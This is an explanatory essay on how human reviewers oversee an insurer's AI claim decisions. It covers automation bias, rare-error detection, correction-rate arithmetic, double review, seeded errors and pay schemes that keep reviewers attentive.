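Reviewers can reduce anchoring by judging the file before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* counts this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. In *EduPanel*, where the experts had scored every video beforehand, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it can't show how much scoring first contributed to this result.

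Reviewers who judge a claim before seeing the AI's decision can anchor on their own answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. Judging first also takes as long as deciding the claim without AI, so an insurer that required it for every claim would lose most of the time AI saves. It is more practical for a small random audit, where the independent verdicts also give a better estimate of the error rate.

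For routine reviews, links to the evidence are a less demanding option. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks debt-collection files against seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to the relevant quotes or tables in the file. They tested it with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with up to ten minutes per case. On average across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and 25.9% faster.

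Students who used the AI assistant caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Among the 18 evaluations in which the creditor had asked for too much money, they caught 94%, while unaided students caught 61%. When checking for the most serious defects, they also accepted more of the valid cases (91% compared with 82%). They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students had been right.

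This is good evidence for the assistant as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because no group saw the same recommendations without them. The students also had more than twice as much time per case as court staff.

A link to an accurate record can still mislead. In the wrong-suburb version of Laura's claim, the AI could cite a genuine weather record that shows a calm day. An employee who clicked the link would see that the record matched the summary and might sign the denial. The screen should therefore show Laura's address beside the location and date of the weather record. Where possible, it should also show evidence against the recommendation, such as a report of a power cut on her street.

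Written explanations have a weaker record than links to evidence. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. A fluent paragraph about why the policy excludes Laura's loss could make a wrong denial more convincing, whereas a link to the exclusion lets the reviewer read the clause.

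In an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students who had to justify their decisions in writing accepted 41% of flawed AI writing suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't have to. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as they would have without the requirement. An insurer that adopts this requirement should apply it to both acceptances and overrides, because asking for reasons only for overrides would make it easier to agree with the AI. Reviewers who handle hundreds of files may also start pasting in the same reason, which a short experiment with students wouldn't reveal.

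Warnings on individual cases can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases, three with deliberate errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either might explain the gain. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong decision could make reviewers less careful.

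The evidence that training reduces automation bias is weaker. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice was flawed, although they might have done even worse without the training. Training in the claims rules may be more useful than general warnings about AI, since many of the SNAP caseworkers' mistakes came from not knowing the rules.

An insurer can also add a second human reader. If each reader catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, two readers together catch 84%. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. In *EduPanel*, all 12 experts accepted the explanation in a biology video as essentially correct. The AI then correctly flagged that the video put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. In aviation research, adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias among pilots.

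The benefit depends on which files the second reader gets. If a second reader checks only the decisions that the first wants to change, the insurer will make fewer false corrections but won't find any errors that the first reader missed. In the earlier calculation with *EduPanel*'s rates, the first reader wanted to change 440 wrong decisions and 1,900 right ones. If the insurer changed a decision only when an equally skilled and independent second reader also wanted to change it, it would correct about 194 errors and wrongly change 190 right decisions. To find missed errors, the second reader also needs to check a sample of the files that the first reader approved, without seeing the first reader's verdict or the AI's.

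## How the correction rate changes as the AI improves

Suppose the insurer's auditors used to change 4.5% of the decisions they reviewed and now change 1%. The AI may have improved, as managers will probably conclude, but the correction rate would also fall if the AI had stayed the same and the auditors had stopped reading the files.

### What the correction rate mixes together

As in the running example, reviewers change a share *d* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones, so the correction rate is

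*c* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term, *pd*, shrinks in the same way whether the AI makes fewer errors or reviewers catch fewer of them. The second term, (1 − *p*)*f*, depends almost entirely on the reviewers, because 1 − *p* rises only from 0.95 to 1 as *p* falls from 5% to zero.

Two insurers can have almost the same correction rate even if one's AI is wrong five times as often. Suppose reviewers at both insurers wrongly change 0.5% of right decisions. At the first, the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, so the correction rate is 0.995%. At the second, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of its errors, so the correction rate is 0.975%. In 20,000 audits, that is 199 changes against 195, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after review, about 1% of the first insurer's reviewed decisions are wrong, compared with about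 5% of the second's.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. Disagreement could also fall because the agent has improved, so an insurer would need a second measurement before drawing either conclusion.

### Three stages of improvement

The next table shows a hypothetical AI as it improves and its reviewers become less attentive. Reviewers check 100,000 decisions at each stage, and *f* stays at 0.5%.

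| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 4,000 | 500 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 1,000 | 500 | 140 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed | 475 | 495 | 499 |
| Correction rate (*c*) | 4.48% | 1.00% | 0.56% |
| Share of corrections that are wrong | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Error rate after review | 1.48% | 1.00% | 0.64% |

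The AI's error rate falls by a factor of 25, but the correction rate falls by a factor of only eight, because it can't drop much below *f*.

Claimants do better at each stage than at the one before. But at the late stage, the reviewers raise the error rate from 0.2% to 0.64%, so claimants would do even better without them.

### Where review starts to do harm

Review lowers the error rate by *pd* and raises it by (1 − *p*)*f*. The two effects cancel when *pd* = (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives a break-even error rate of

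*p* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Below that rate, review makes decisions worse on average. With *f* at 0.5%, the break-even rate is 0.62% for reviewers who catch 80% of errors, 0.99% for those who catch 50% and 1.64% for those who catch 30%. As reviewers become less attentive, the break-even rate rises toward the AI's falling error rate. In Dong and colleagues' study of video ratings, experts disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct scores. If they changed every score they disagreed with, their break-even rate would be 18.5%.

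The formula counts all mistakes equally. At the late stage, reviewers make about 8.3 false corrections for each real one. If the decisions are denials of surgery, a missed error may leave a patient without an operation, while a false correction makes the insurer pay for one that the policy excludes. An insurer that considers a missed error more than 8.3 times as bad as a false correction should keep reviewing.

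It could also have a second, equally skilled reviewer confirm every change. About 18 of the 60 real corrections would then remain, along with two or three of the 499 false ones, so review would help slightly.

What the reviewer knows partly determines whether human review must eventually make decisions worse as the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable AI will outperform a person using it if the person ignores how far their information overlaps. A nurse who reads the same notes as the AI might count her own impression as independent confirmation when it rests on the same sentence. In this model, people who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always add something. An employee who phones the hospital is therefore more likely to stay useful than one who rereads the file.

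### More decisions, more errors

The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose the error rate of the insurer's AI falls from 5% to 2.5%, while the insurer increases the number of decisions the AI makes from one million to three million. The AI's errors rise from 50,000 to 75,000.

The audit would suggest the opposite, because auditors who still check 20,000 decisions and catch 60% of the errors they see would correct 300 errors instead of 600. Meanwhile, uncorrected errors would rise from 49,400 to 74,700. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can grow with volume.

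The AI's errors rise whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. But total errors can still fall if the AI took over the extra claims from staff. If staff used to get 4% of those two million claims wrong, the switch to AI cut total errors from 130,000 to 75,000. The rise in the AI's errors is worrying if the extra claims are new. Naito gives the example of patent applications to the Japan Patent Office, which reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Claimants with similar tools might file more claims too.

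### Why people miss rare errors

The falling detection rates in the table are invented, but there is good reason to expect something like them. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a T among Ls or a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. The rarer the target, the more often people miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

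People who expect to find nothing may stop looking sooner, or demand more evidence before they decide they have found something. An employee reviewing the denial of Laura's food-spoilage claim might close the file before reaching the weather record, or might notice the unfamiliar suburb and assume there is a good reason for it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't measurably change. Expertise didn't clearly change the size of the shift.

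The average is probably somewhat inflated, since the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. It also compares rare targets with targets that appear about half the time. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about what happens when an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.2%.

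The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and in some tasks it disappeared or reversed without that feedback. Claims auditors who rarely find out whether they were right may therefore be less affected than airport screeners in a laboratory.

However, auditors can learn from other sources that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew the share of cancerous cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to be wrong about the same cells. An insurer that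 tells its auditors that the AI is 99.8% accurate might therefore lower their detection rate.

### Whether false corrections fall as well

People who become reluctant to report a target also raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this pattern in X-ray baggage searches, where both hits and false alarms fell when threats became rare. If claims reviewers behave the same way, *f* won't stay at 0.5% as it does in the table.

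Psychologists usually model such judgments by assuming that a reviewer forms a noisy impression of how suspicious each decision is and changes those above a threshold. In this model, the impressions have the same spread for wrong decisions as for right ones. If a reviewer starts with a detection rate of 80% and a false-correction rate of 0.5%, then raises the threshold until the detection rate is 50%, the false-correction rate falls to about 0.03%. At a detection rate of 30%, it is about 0.004%. The error rate after review would then be 0.53% at the middle stage and 0.14% at the late one. Both are lower than the AI's own error rate, so review would still help, though not by much.

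False corrections that come from misunderstanding a rule may be more persistent. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a policy excludes physiotherapy will keep believing it however accurate the AI becomes.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment with recruiters found many false corrections even when the AI made no errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and judge whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The CVs described real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they were told roughly how accurate it was.

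The recruiters with the perfect algorithm were right only about 85% of the time, so they must have rejected about 15% of its recommendations, all of them correct. They did this even though they had been told it was right in more than 99% of cases.

The experiment is better known for the claim that recruiters did worse with the 85% algorithm than with the 75% one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good algorithm gives people less reason to make an effort. In his model, a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but recruiters make the effort only when the algorithm leaves enough doubt. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless algorithm, because the recruiter checks everything, and with a flawless one, but less accurate in between.

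The evidence for such a dip is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The one-percentage-point gap between the two algorithms could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline statistically significant.

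The effect on effort is more convincing. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on a CV. Those with the better algorithm took about as long, and those with the worse one took nine or ten seconds longer. So the worse algorithm seems to have made recruiters more careful, but there is little sign that the better one made them less careful.

Collins points out that recruiters with the 85% algorithm were more than ten points less accurate than the algorithm alone, and would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Collins expected the accuracy result not to replicate, but was more optimistic about the result for time and effort. No direct replication seems to have appeared since. The recruiters' task was unusually hard because CVs contain little evidence of mathematical ability, so claims reviewers with a policy and a complete file should make fewer false corrections.

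### Tests with current AI systems

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect.

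In earlier interviews for the same study, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This fits the idea that detection falls as the AI improves, but a proper test would need to compare a reliable agent with an unreliable one over a long period, and the experiment didn't do that.

Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better AI. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI draft for an error. If there is one, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

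1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find. The worker keeps checking until another minute costs more than it is expected to save. In Lijo's example, *κ* is five minutes, and an error that gets through costs 590 minutes more than one that the worker catches. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85%.

Above this threshold, the worker always checks just enough to let errors through in 0.85% of drafts. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the best detection rate is 83%. At an error rate of 1% it is 15%, and at 0.2% the worker shouldn't check at all. Better AI therefore saves the worker time, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. The model assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate and bears the full cost of a missed error, but most claims reviewers do neither.

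Lijo tested what happens when that belief is wrong, using an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked business briefs containing nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let none of the errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it checked less. The result is useful to an insurer that plans to use an AI checker, but it isn't direct evidence about human reviewers.

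The evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare is strong for visual search but still mostly indirect for people who review AI decisions.

### When detection holds up

A better AI can also help reviewers find errors. Law students who used Worledge and colleagues' assistant caught more errors than unaided students, and their confidence rose only slightly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested people fact-checking AI-written sentences. Choosing between the human and AI ratings based on confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone. Showing people only search results and relevant passages avoided the over-reliance that came from also showing them the AI's verdict.

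Targeting helps for a different reason. If staff review only flagged cases and most flags are right, most of the cases they see contain errors, however rare errors are overall. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, most flags marked real errors, so reviewers had little reason to expect a case to be error-free. The combined method brought 26 jurisdictions below the 6% target when reviewers' success rate on those errors was 80%, 24 when it was 60%, and 27 when it was 100%. Random audits don't have this protection, because the error rate among the cases they sample falls along with the AI's.

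Even attentive reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors if the AI stops making the obvious ones. Suppose 4% of decisions contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 1% contain a subtle one, which they catch 40% of the time. The overall detection rate is 80%. If an update eliminates all the obvious errors, the detection rate drops to 40%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

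Reviewers have more trouble finding subtle errors, as Dong and colleagues' experts did with the smaller planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found that almost all the AI systems it tested caught more of the blatant errors inserted into scientific papers than of the subtle ones. But an improvement to the AI may not remove the errors that are easiest to spot first. An update that teaches the AI to interpret policy exclusions correctly might leave mostly misread dates, which reviewers can easily catch.

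### Telling a better AI from a worse reviewer

An insurer can separate *p* from *d* by having two people review the same decisions independently. Suppose they check 1,000 decisions without seeing each other's answers, and the insurer confirms every error they report against the reference standard. The first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Her 30 should therefore be about half the total, so there are about 60. In general,

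total errors ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both

This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count animals. Together the reviewers found 50 of an estimated 60 errors, so about ten remain undiscovered. The AI's error rate is about 6%. The first reviewer caught about 67% of the errors, and the second caught about 50%. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be from 50 to 70.

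The method assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find than any other error. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer catches 70% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 40, with about 25 in common, so the formula estimates 64 errors instead of 100. It also puts each reviewer's detection rate at 62.5%, when the true rate is 40%.

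The capture-recapture estimate leaves out errors that nobody can find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The tenant's undeclared job is also an omission. An insurer should therefore treat the capture-recapture total as a probable minimum.

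Double review also takes more work as the AI improves. If 0.2% of decisions are wrong, two people would each have to check 30,000 decisions to encounter about 60 errors.

A fixed test set of old claims takes less work to reuse because the insurer establishes the right answers only once. It can run each new version of the AI on these claims to see whether *p* has changed. To track *d*, it gives reviewers the same claims and AI decisions each time, including, say, 100 wrong decisions. Since the decisions don't change, a drop in the number of errors caught must come from the reviewers or chance. With 100 wrong decisions, the margin of error for *d* is about ten percentage points.

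Old cases become less useful over time, however, because reviewers may remember them, policies change, and a new AI may make kinds of errors that the old one never did. Reviewers may also pay more attention if they know they are being tested, so the insurer should mix the cases into ordinary work.

Seeded errors are decisions known to be wrong that an insurer mixes with real ones and removes before they affect anyone. Using them would quickly distinguish the two insurers from the start of this section. Of 200 seeded errors, reviewers at the first insurer would catch about 100, and those at the second about 20. Putting these detection rates into *p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), with the seeds left out of *c*, gives error rates of 1% and 5%. The insurer still needs to estimate *f*, which it can do through re-audits.

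The result depends on which errors the insurer plants. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures that came from another company's accounts, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real errors, the insurer will overestimate *d* and underestimate *p*.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. An AI that is wrong 0.2% of the time makes about 40 errors in 20,000 audited decisions, so adding 200 seeds makes errors six times as common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that scattering known targets among the real images, with feedback after each, helped people find more of the real targets, mainly those that resembled the known ones. Reviewers in a seeded audit may therefore catch more errors than they would in ordinary work, especially errors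 like the seeds. The insurer can reduce this bias by planting a few errors at a time over a longer period, and by copying them from mistakes exposed by recent appeals and repeat audits.

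## Paying reviewers to stay attentive when errors are rare

An insurer whose reviewers miss errors might try paying them to look harder, but it can't observe how hard they look. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the insurer as the principal and the reviewer as the agent. The insurer has to pay for something it can observe, such as whether the final decision was right. But the AI is usually right, so a reviewer who reads the whole file and one who clicks "accept" after five seconds usually hand in the same answer.

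Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argued in a 2025 working paper that the pay that keeps reviewers attentive has to rise as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

### The price of catching half the errors

A simple model shows how the paradox arises. A reviewer's effort *e* runs from 0 to 1 and catches a share *e* of the AI's errors. It costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The insurer pays a reward *R* for every correct output. An output is correct if the AI was right, or if it was wrong and the reviewer noticed, so the reviewer can expect to gain

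*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate *pR* and the cost at the rate *e*. The reviewer therefore does best by choosing

*e* = *pR*

To keep effort at 0.5, the insurer has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

| AI's error rate (*p*) | Reward per correct output (*R*) | Expected payment per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

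Effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per decision in every row. If that is worth $1, the expected payment rises from $38 to about $4,000. Almost all of this payment is due to the AI's accuracy. In the last row, a reviewer who accepted every decision without reading it would still collect 499.50 on average, or $3,996.

No insurer would pay $4,000 to get $1 of effort. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon found that a firm may instead delay adopting better AI, let the AI work unchecked, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do this even when people working with a good AI would get the best results.

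In the model, a worse AI can leave fewer errors after review. With the reward fixed at 50, an AI that is wrong 2% of the time gives reviewers reason to catch every error. If an update halves the error rate to 1%, effort drops to 0.5, and 0.5% of reviewed decisions are wrong instead of none. Dell'Acqua's model has a similar dip in performance, although his experiment gave only weak evidence for it. But an insurer that audits 2% of its claims would do worse with the less accurate AI, because nobody would correct the extra errors in the other 98%.

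Stanford economist Susan Athey and her colleagues had earlier found that better AI can hurt a firm by reducing human effort. In their model, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), a firm may benefit from leaving the final decision to people even when the AI would decide better, because having authority motivates them to pay attention.

Effort also depends on how often reviewers think the AI is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time but they think it is wrong 0.1% of the time, a reward of 50 produces an effort of 0.05 instead of 0.5. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among many projects. If the workers judge the AI's accuracy correctly, better AI improves total performance because they spend the time saved on more projects. If they overestimate its accuracy, they can cut their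 effort so much that better AI reduces total performance.

The same pay rate may also affect similar reviewers very differently. In Huang and colleagues' model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to check can lead one to verify carefully and the other to leave the task to the AI.

### Why cleverer payment rules struggle too

Yin and colleagues proved two theorems about payments that depend only on accuracy. They assume that each extra bit of effort is at least as burdensome for reviewers as the last and catches no more errors than the last. They also assume that reviewers know the AI's error rate and the payment rule, and that no payment is negative.

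If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and reviewers care only about their average pay, then keeping effort above any fixed positive level takes an expected payment per decision of at least

*C* / *p*

where *C* depends on the level of effort. The more general theorem covers any rule based on which outputs are correct, as long as an extra correct output never lowers the payment. The minimum is then

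*μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*))

where *μ* measures how much a reviewer values a given payment, and *μ*⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For reviewers who care only about average pay, this is just *C* log(1/*p*). Both limits grow without bound as *p* approaches zero, but at very different speeds. When *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold, while log(1/*p*) only triples.

Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because they rarely include an AI error. If the insurer verifies 2% of outputs and rewards only those it finds correct, the reward has to be 50 times as large to have the same effect. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward is 25,000 per verified correct output, and the expected payment per decision is still 499.75. Mixing in old claims with known answers doesn't help either if reviewers see the AI's ordinary recommendations, because those are right on 999 claims out of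 1,000.

The insurer could also pay reviewers for agreeing with each other. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) studies a firm that gets no signal of its workers' effort and can't charge them penalties, so it monitors them by giving some tasks to more than one person. But claims reviewers who all see the same AI recommendation can agree every time by accepting it.

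An insurer can avoid the general theorem's result by designing a payment rule for the AI it has, because the proof requires a single rule that sustains effort at every possible error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the insurer pays a prize only when a batch of 1,000 decisions contains no errors after review. A reviewer who accepts everything wins the prize 37% of the time, and one who catches half the errors wins it 61% of the time. A prize of about 824 is enough to keep effort at 0.5, and it costs 0.50 per decision instead of 499.75. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the same prize would sustain an effort of less than 0.08, so the insurer would need larger batches and a larger prize.

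This rule costs little in wages, but someone has to compare all 1,000 decisions with the reference standard, which leaves little reason to employ the reviewer. If the insurer instead verified a random 2% of decisions, the reviewer would have to complete about 50,000 reviews for 1,000 to be verified. At twenty minutes per review, one reviewer would need about ten years to earn or lose the prize.

### Penalties, dismissal and professional duty

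The theorems don't apply if the insurer can deduct money from the reviewer's pay. Suppose it pays a flat wage and deducts *L* for every wrong output. The reviewer then chooses *e* = *pL*, so *L* still has to be 500 to get *e* = 0.5 when *p* is 0.1%. But the insurer rarely makes the deduction, because only 0.05% of outputs are wrong after review. The reviewer loses an average of 0.25 per decision, whatever the error rate. A flat wage of 0.375 covers both the expected deductions and the effort, so the insurer's net cost is 0.125, which equals the cost of the effort.

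With the same dollar conversion as before, a reviewer would earn $3 per decision and owe $4,000 for each missed error. If the insurer verified only 2% of outputs, the penalty would have to be $200,000. Few employees could pay that, so the assumption that payments can't be negative is reasonable for ordinary staff.

The insurer can also threaten dismissal, but losing the job costs a reviewer only the difference between its value and that of their best alternative. Suppose that difference is $20,000, and the insurer verifies 2% of outputs and dismisses any reviewer it catches making an error. Each missed error then costs the reviewer $400 on average. That sustains an effort of 0.5 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but only 0.05 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Damage to the reviewer's reputation would increase the penalty, but its effect on effort would shrink in the same way as errors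 became rarer.

Professional duty may sustain attention better than the enjoyment of catching mistakes, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to catch. A nurse who would be ashamed to sign an unread denial has a reason to read it however accurate the AI becomes. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but the Initiative gives no data on how much norms contribute.

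The theorems also don't cover paying reviewers for visible steps, such as opening the weather record in Laura's claim. But the insurer could tell from its log only that the reviewer had opened the record, not whether they had read it.

### Bonuses for catching seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks, in a random share *ρ* of cases and paying a bonus *b* each time a reviewer corrects one. Reviewers can't tell which cases contain seeds, so they have a reason to check every case. If effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of errors and costs *c*(*e*), reviewers choose the effort at which

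*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

where the primes denote rates of change. In the simple model, this reduces to

*e* = *ρb*

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula. With 2% seeding and a bonus of 25, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. Reviewers catch half of the seeds, so the bonuses cost 0.25 per decision on average, or $2 instead of about $4,000. The insurer also has to build the seeds and pay reviewers for the time they spend on them.

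In a year with 20,000 audits, 400 cases would contain planted errors. Reviewers would catch about 200 of them and earn $200 for each, or $40,000 in total. Planting errors in 1% of cases instead of 2% and doubling the bonus to $400 would produce the same effort for the same money, and free 200 audits for real decisions. But if reviewers dislike uncertain pay, the insurer gets more effort for its money from frequent small bonuses.

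In this simple model, reviewers never change a correct decision, but real reviewers could exploit the bonus by changing every decision. If the only possible answers are approve and deny, a reviewer who reversed every decision without reading any of them would catch every seeded error and earn twice as much as an honest colleague.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend recording false alarms as well as missed errors. They combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone tells right from wrong:

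*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. An auditor who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of right decisions scores 2.6. One who catches 75% but wrongly changes 5% scores only 2.3. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so a test of that size could not reliably tell these two auditors apart. An insurer could withhold bonuses from reviewers who change too many right decisions, or pay only when they identify the evidence of an error.

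Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated reviewers. In one test, the reviewers labelled survey data used to estimate how many Americans approved of political messages after the 2020 election. The scheme reached a given precision with about 80% less money than the alternatives, and with about 70% less in a test with protein data. It still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when the reviewers responded to money only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designer had assumed. The simulated reviewers chose their effort by the model's own formula, so these tests can't show whether real people would respond to the bonuses the same way.

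### Fake weapons in airport scans

Many airports already seed their security screeners' work with fake threats. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real bag, gives screeners feedback, and records the share of fake threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch less than a minimum share to retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). This works more like a limited penalty than a bonus.

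At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it, though the airports may also have differed in other ways. In their own experiments, known targets helped people even without feedback, apparently by making those targets seem more common. Seeds may therefore counter the low-prevalence effect even if the insurer pays no bonuses.

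*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases, or seeding, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. An insurer should therefore compare seeding with a second reader before paying for either.

Airports have also had trouble making the fakes convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

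### Recognisable seeds and confused claimants

If reviewers can recognise seeds, the insurer could badly overestimate how many real errors they catch. Suppose the insurer seeds 2% of cases, but reviewers recognise three quarters of the seeds at a glance because the altered summaries read oddly. Only about 0.5% of the remaining cases are seeds, so with a bonus of 25, effort on those cases falls from 0.5 to 0.13. Reviewers still catch 78% of all the seeds, so the insurer may conclude that they catch 78% of the AI's real errors, when they catch only 13%.

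Yin and colleagues prefer seeds made from the AI's own past mistakes because they look like real errors. Altering correct outputs is easier on a large scale, but the resulting seeds are easier to spot. Changes to amounts of money must exceed the insurer's tolerance without being obvious. They worry less about reviewers recognizing seeds when most of the work is finding the error, because reviewers still have to read the file carefully to find the seed.

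Bonuses also won't restore a skill that reviewers have lost. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual test. Those who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

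The insurer must also keep seeded decisions away from claimants. Suppose it turns Laura's approved claim into a false denial to test a reviewer. The system must not send Laura the denial if the reviewer accepts it, or pay her twice if the reviewer reverses it. The insurer can copy a closed claim into a test record that isn't connected to its payment and letter systems. It should also keep the record out of its error statistics and the AI's training data.

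A conscientious reviewer might still phone Laura about a denial that never happened. The insurer could route such calls to a colleague who plays the claimant, but that would reveal the test. Seeding therefore works better for errors that reviewers can find in the file than for errors that take outside investigation, such as the tenant's undeclared job.

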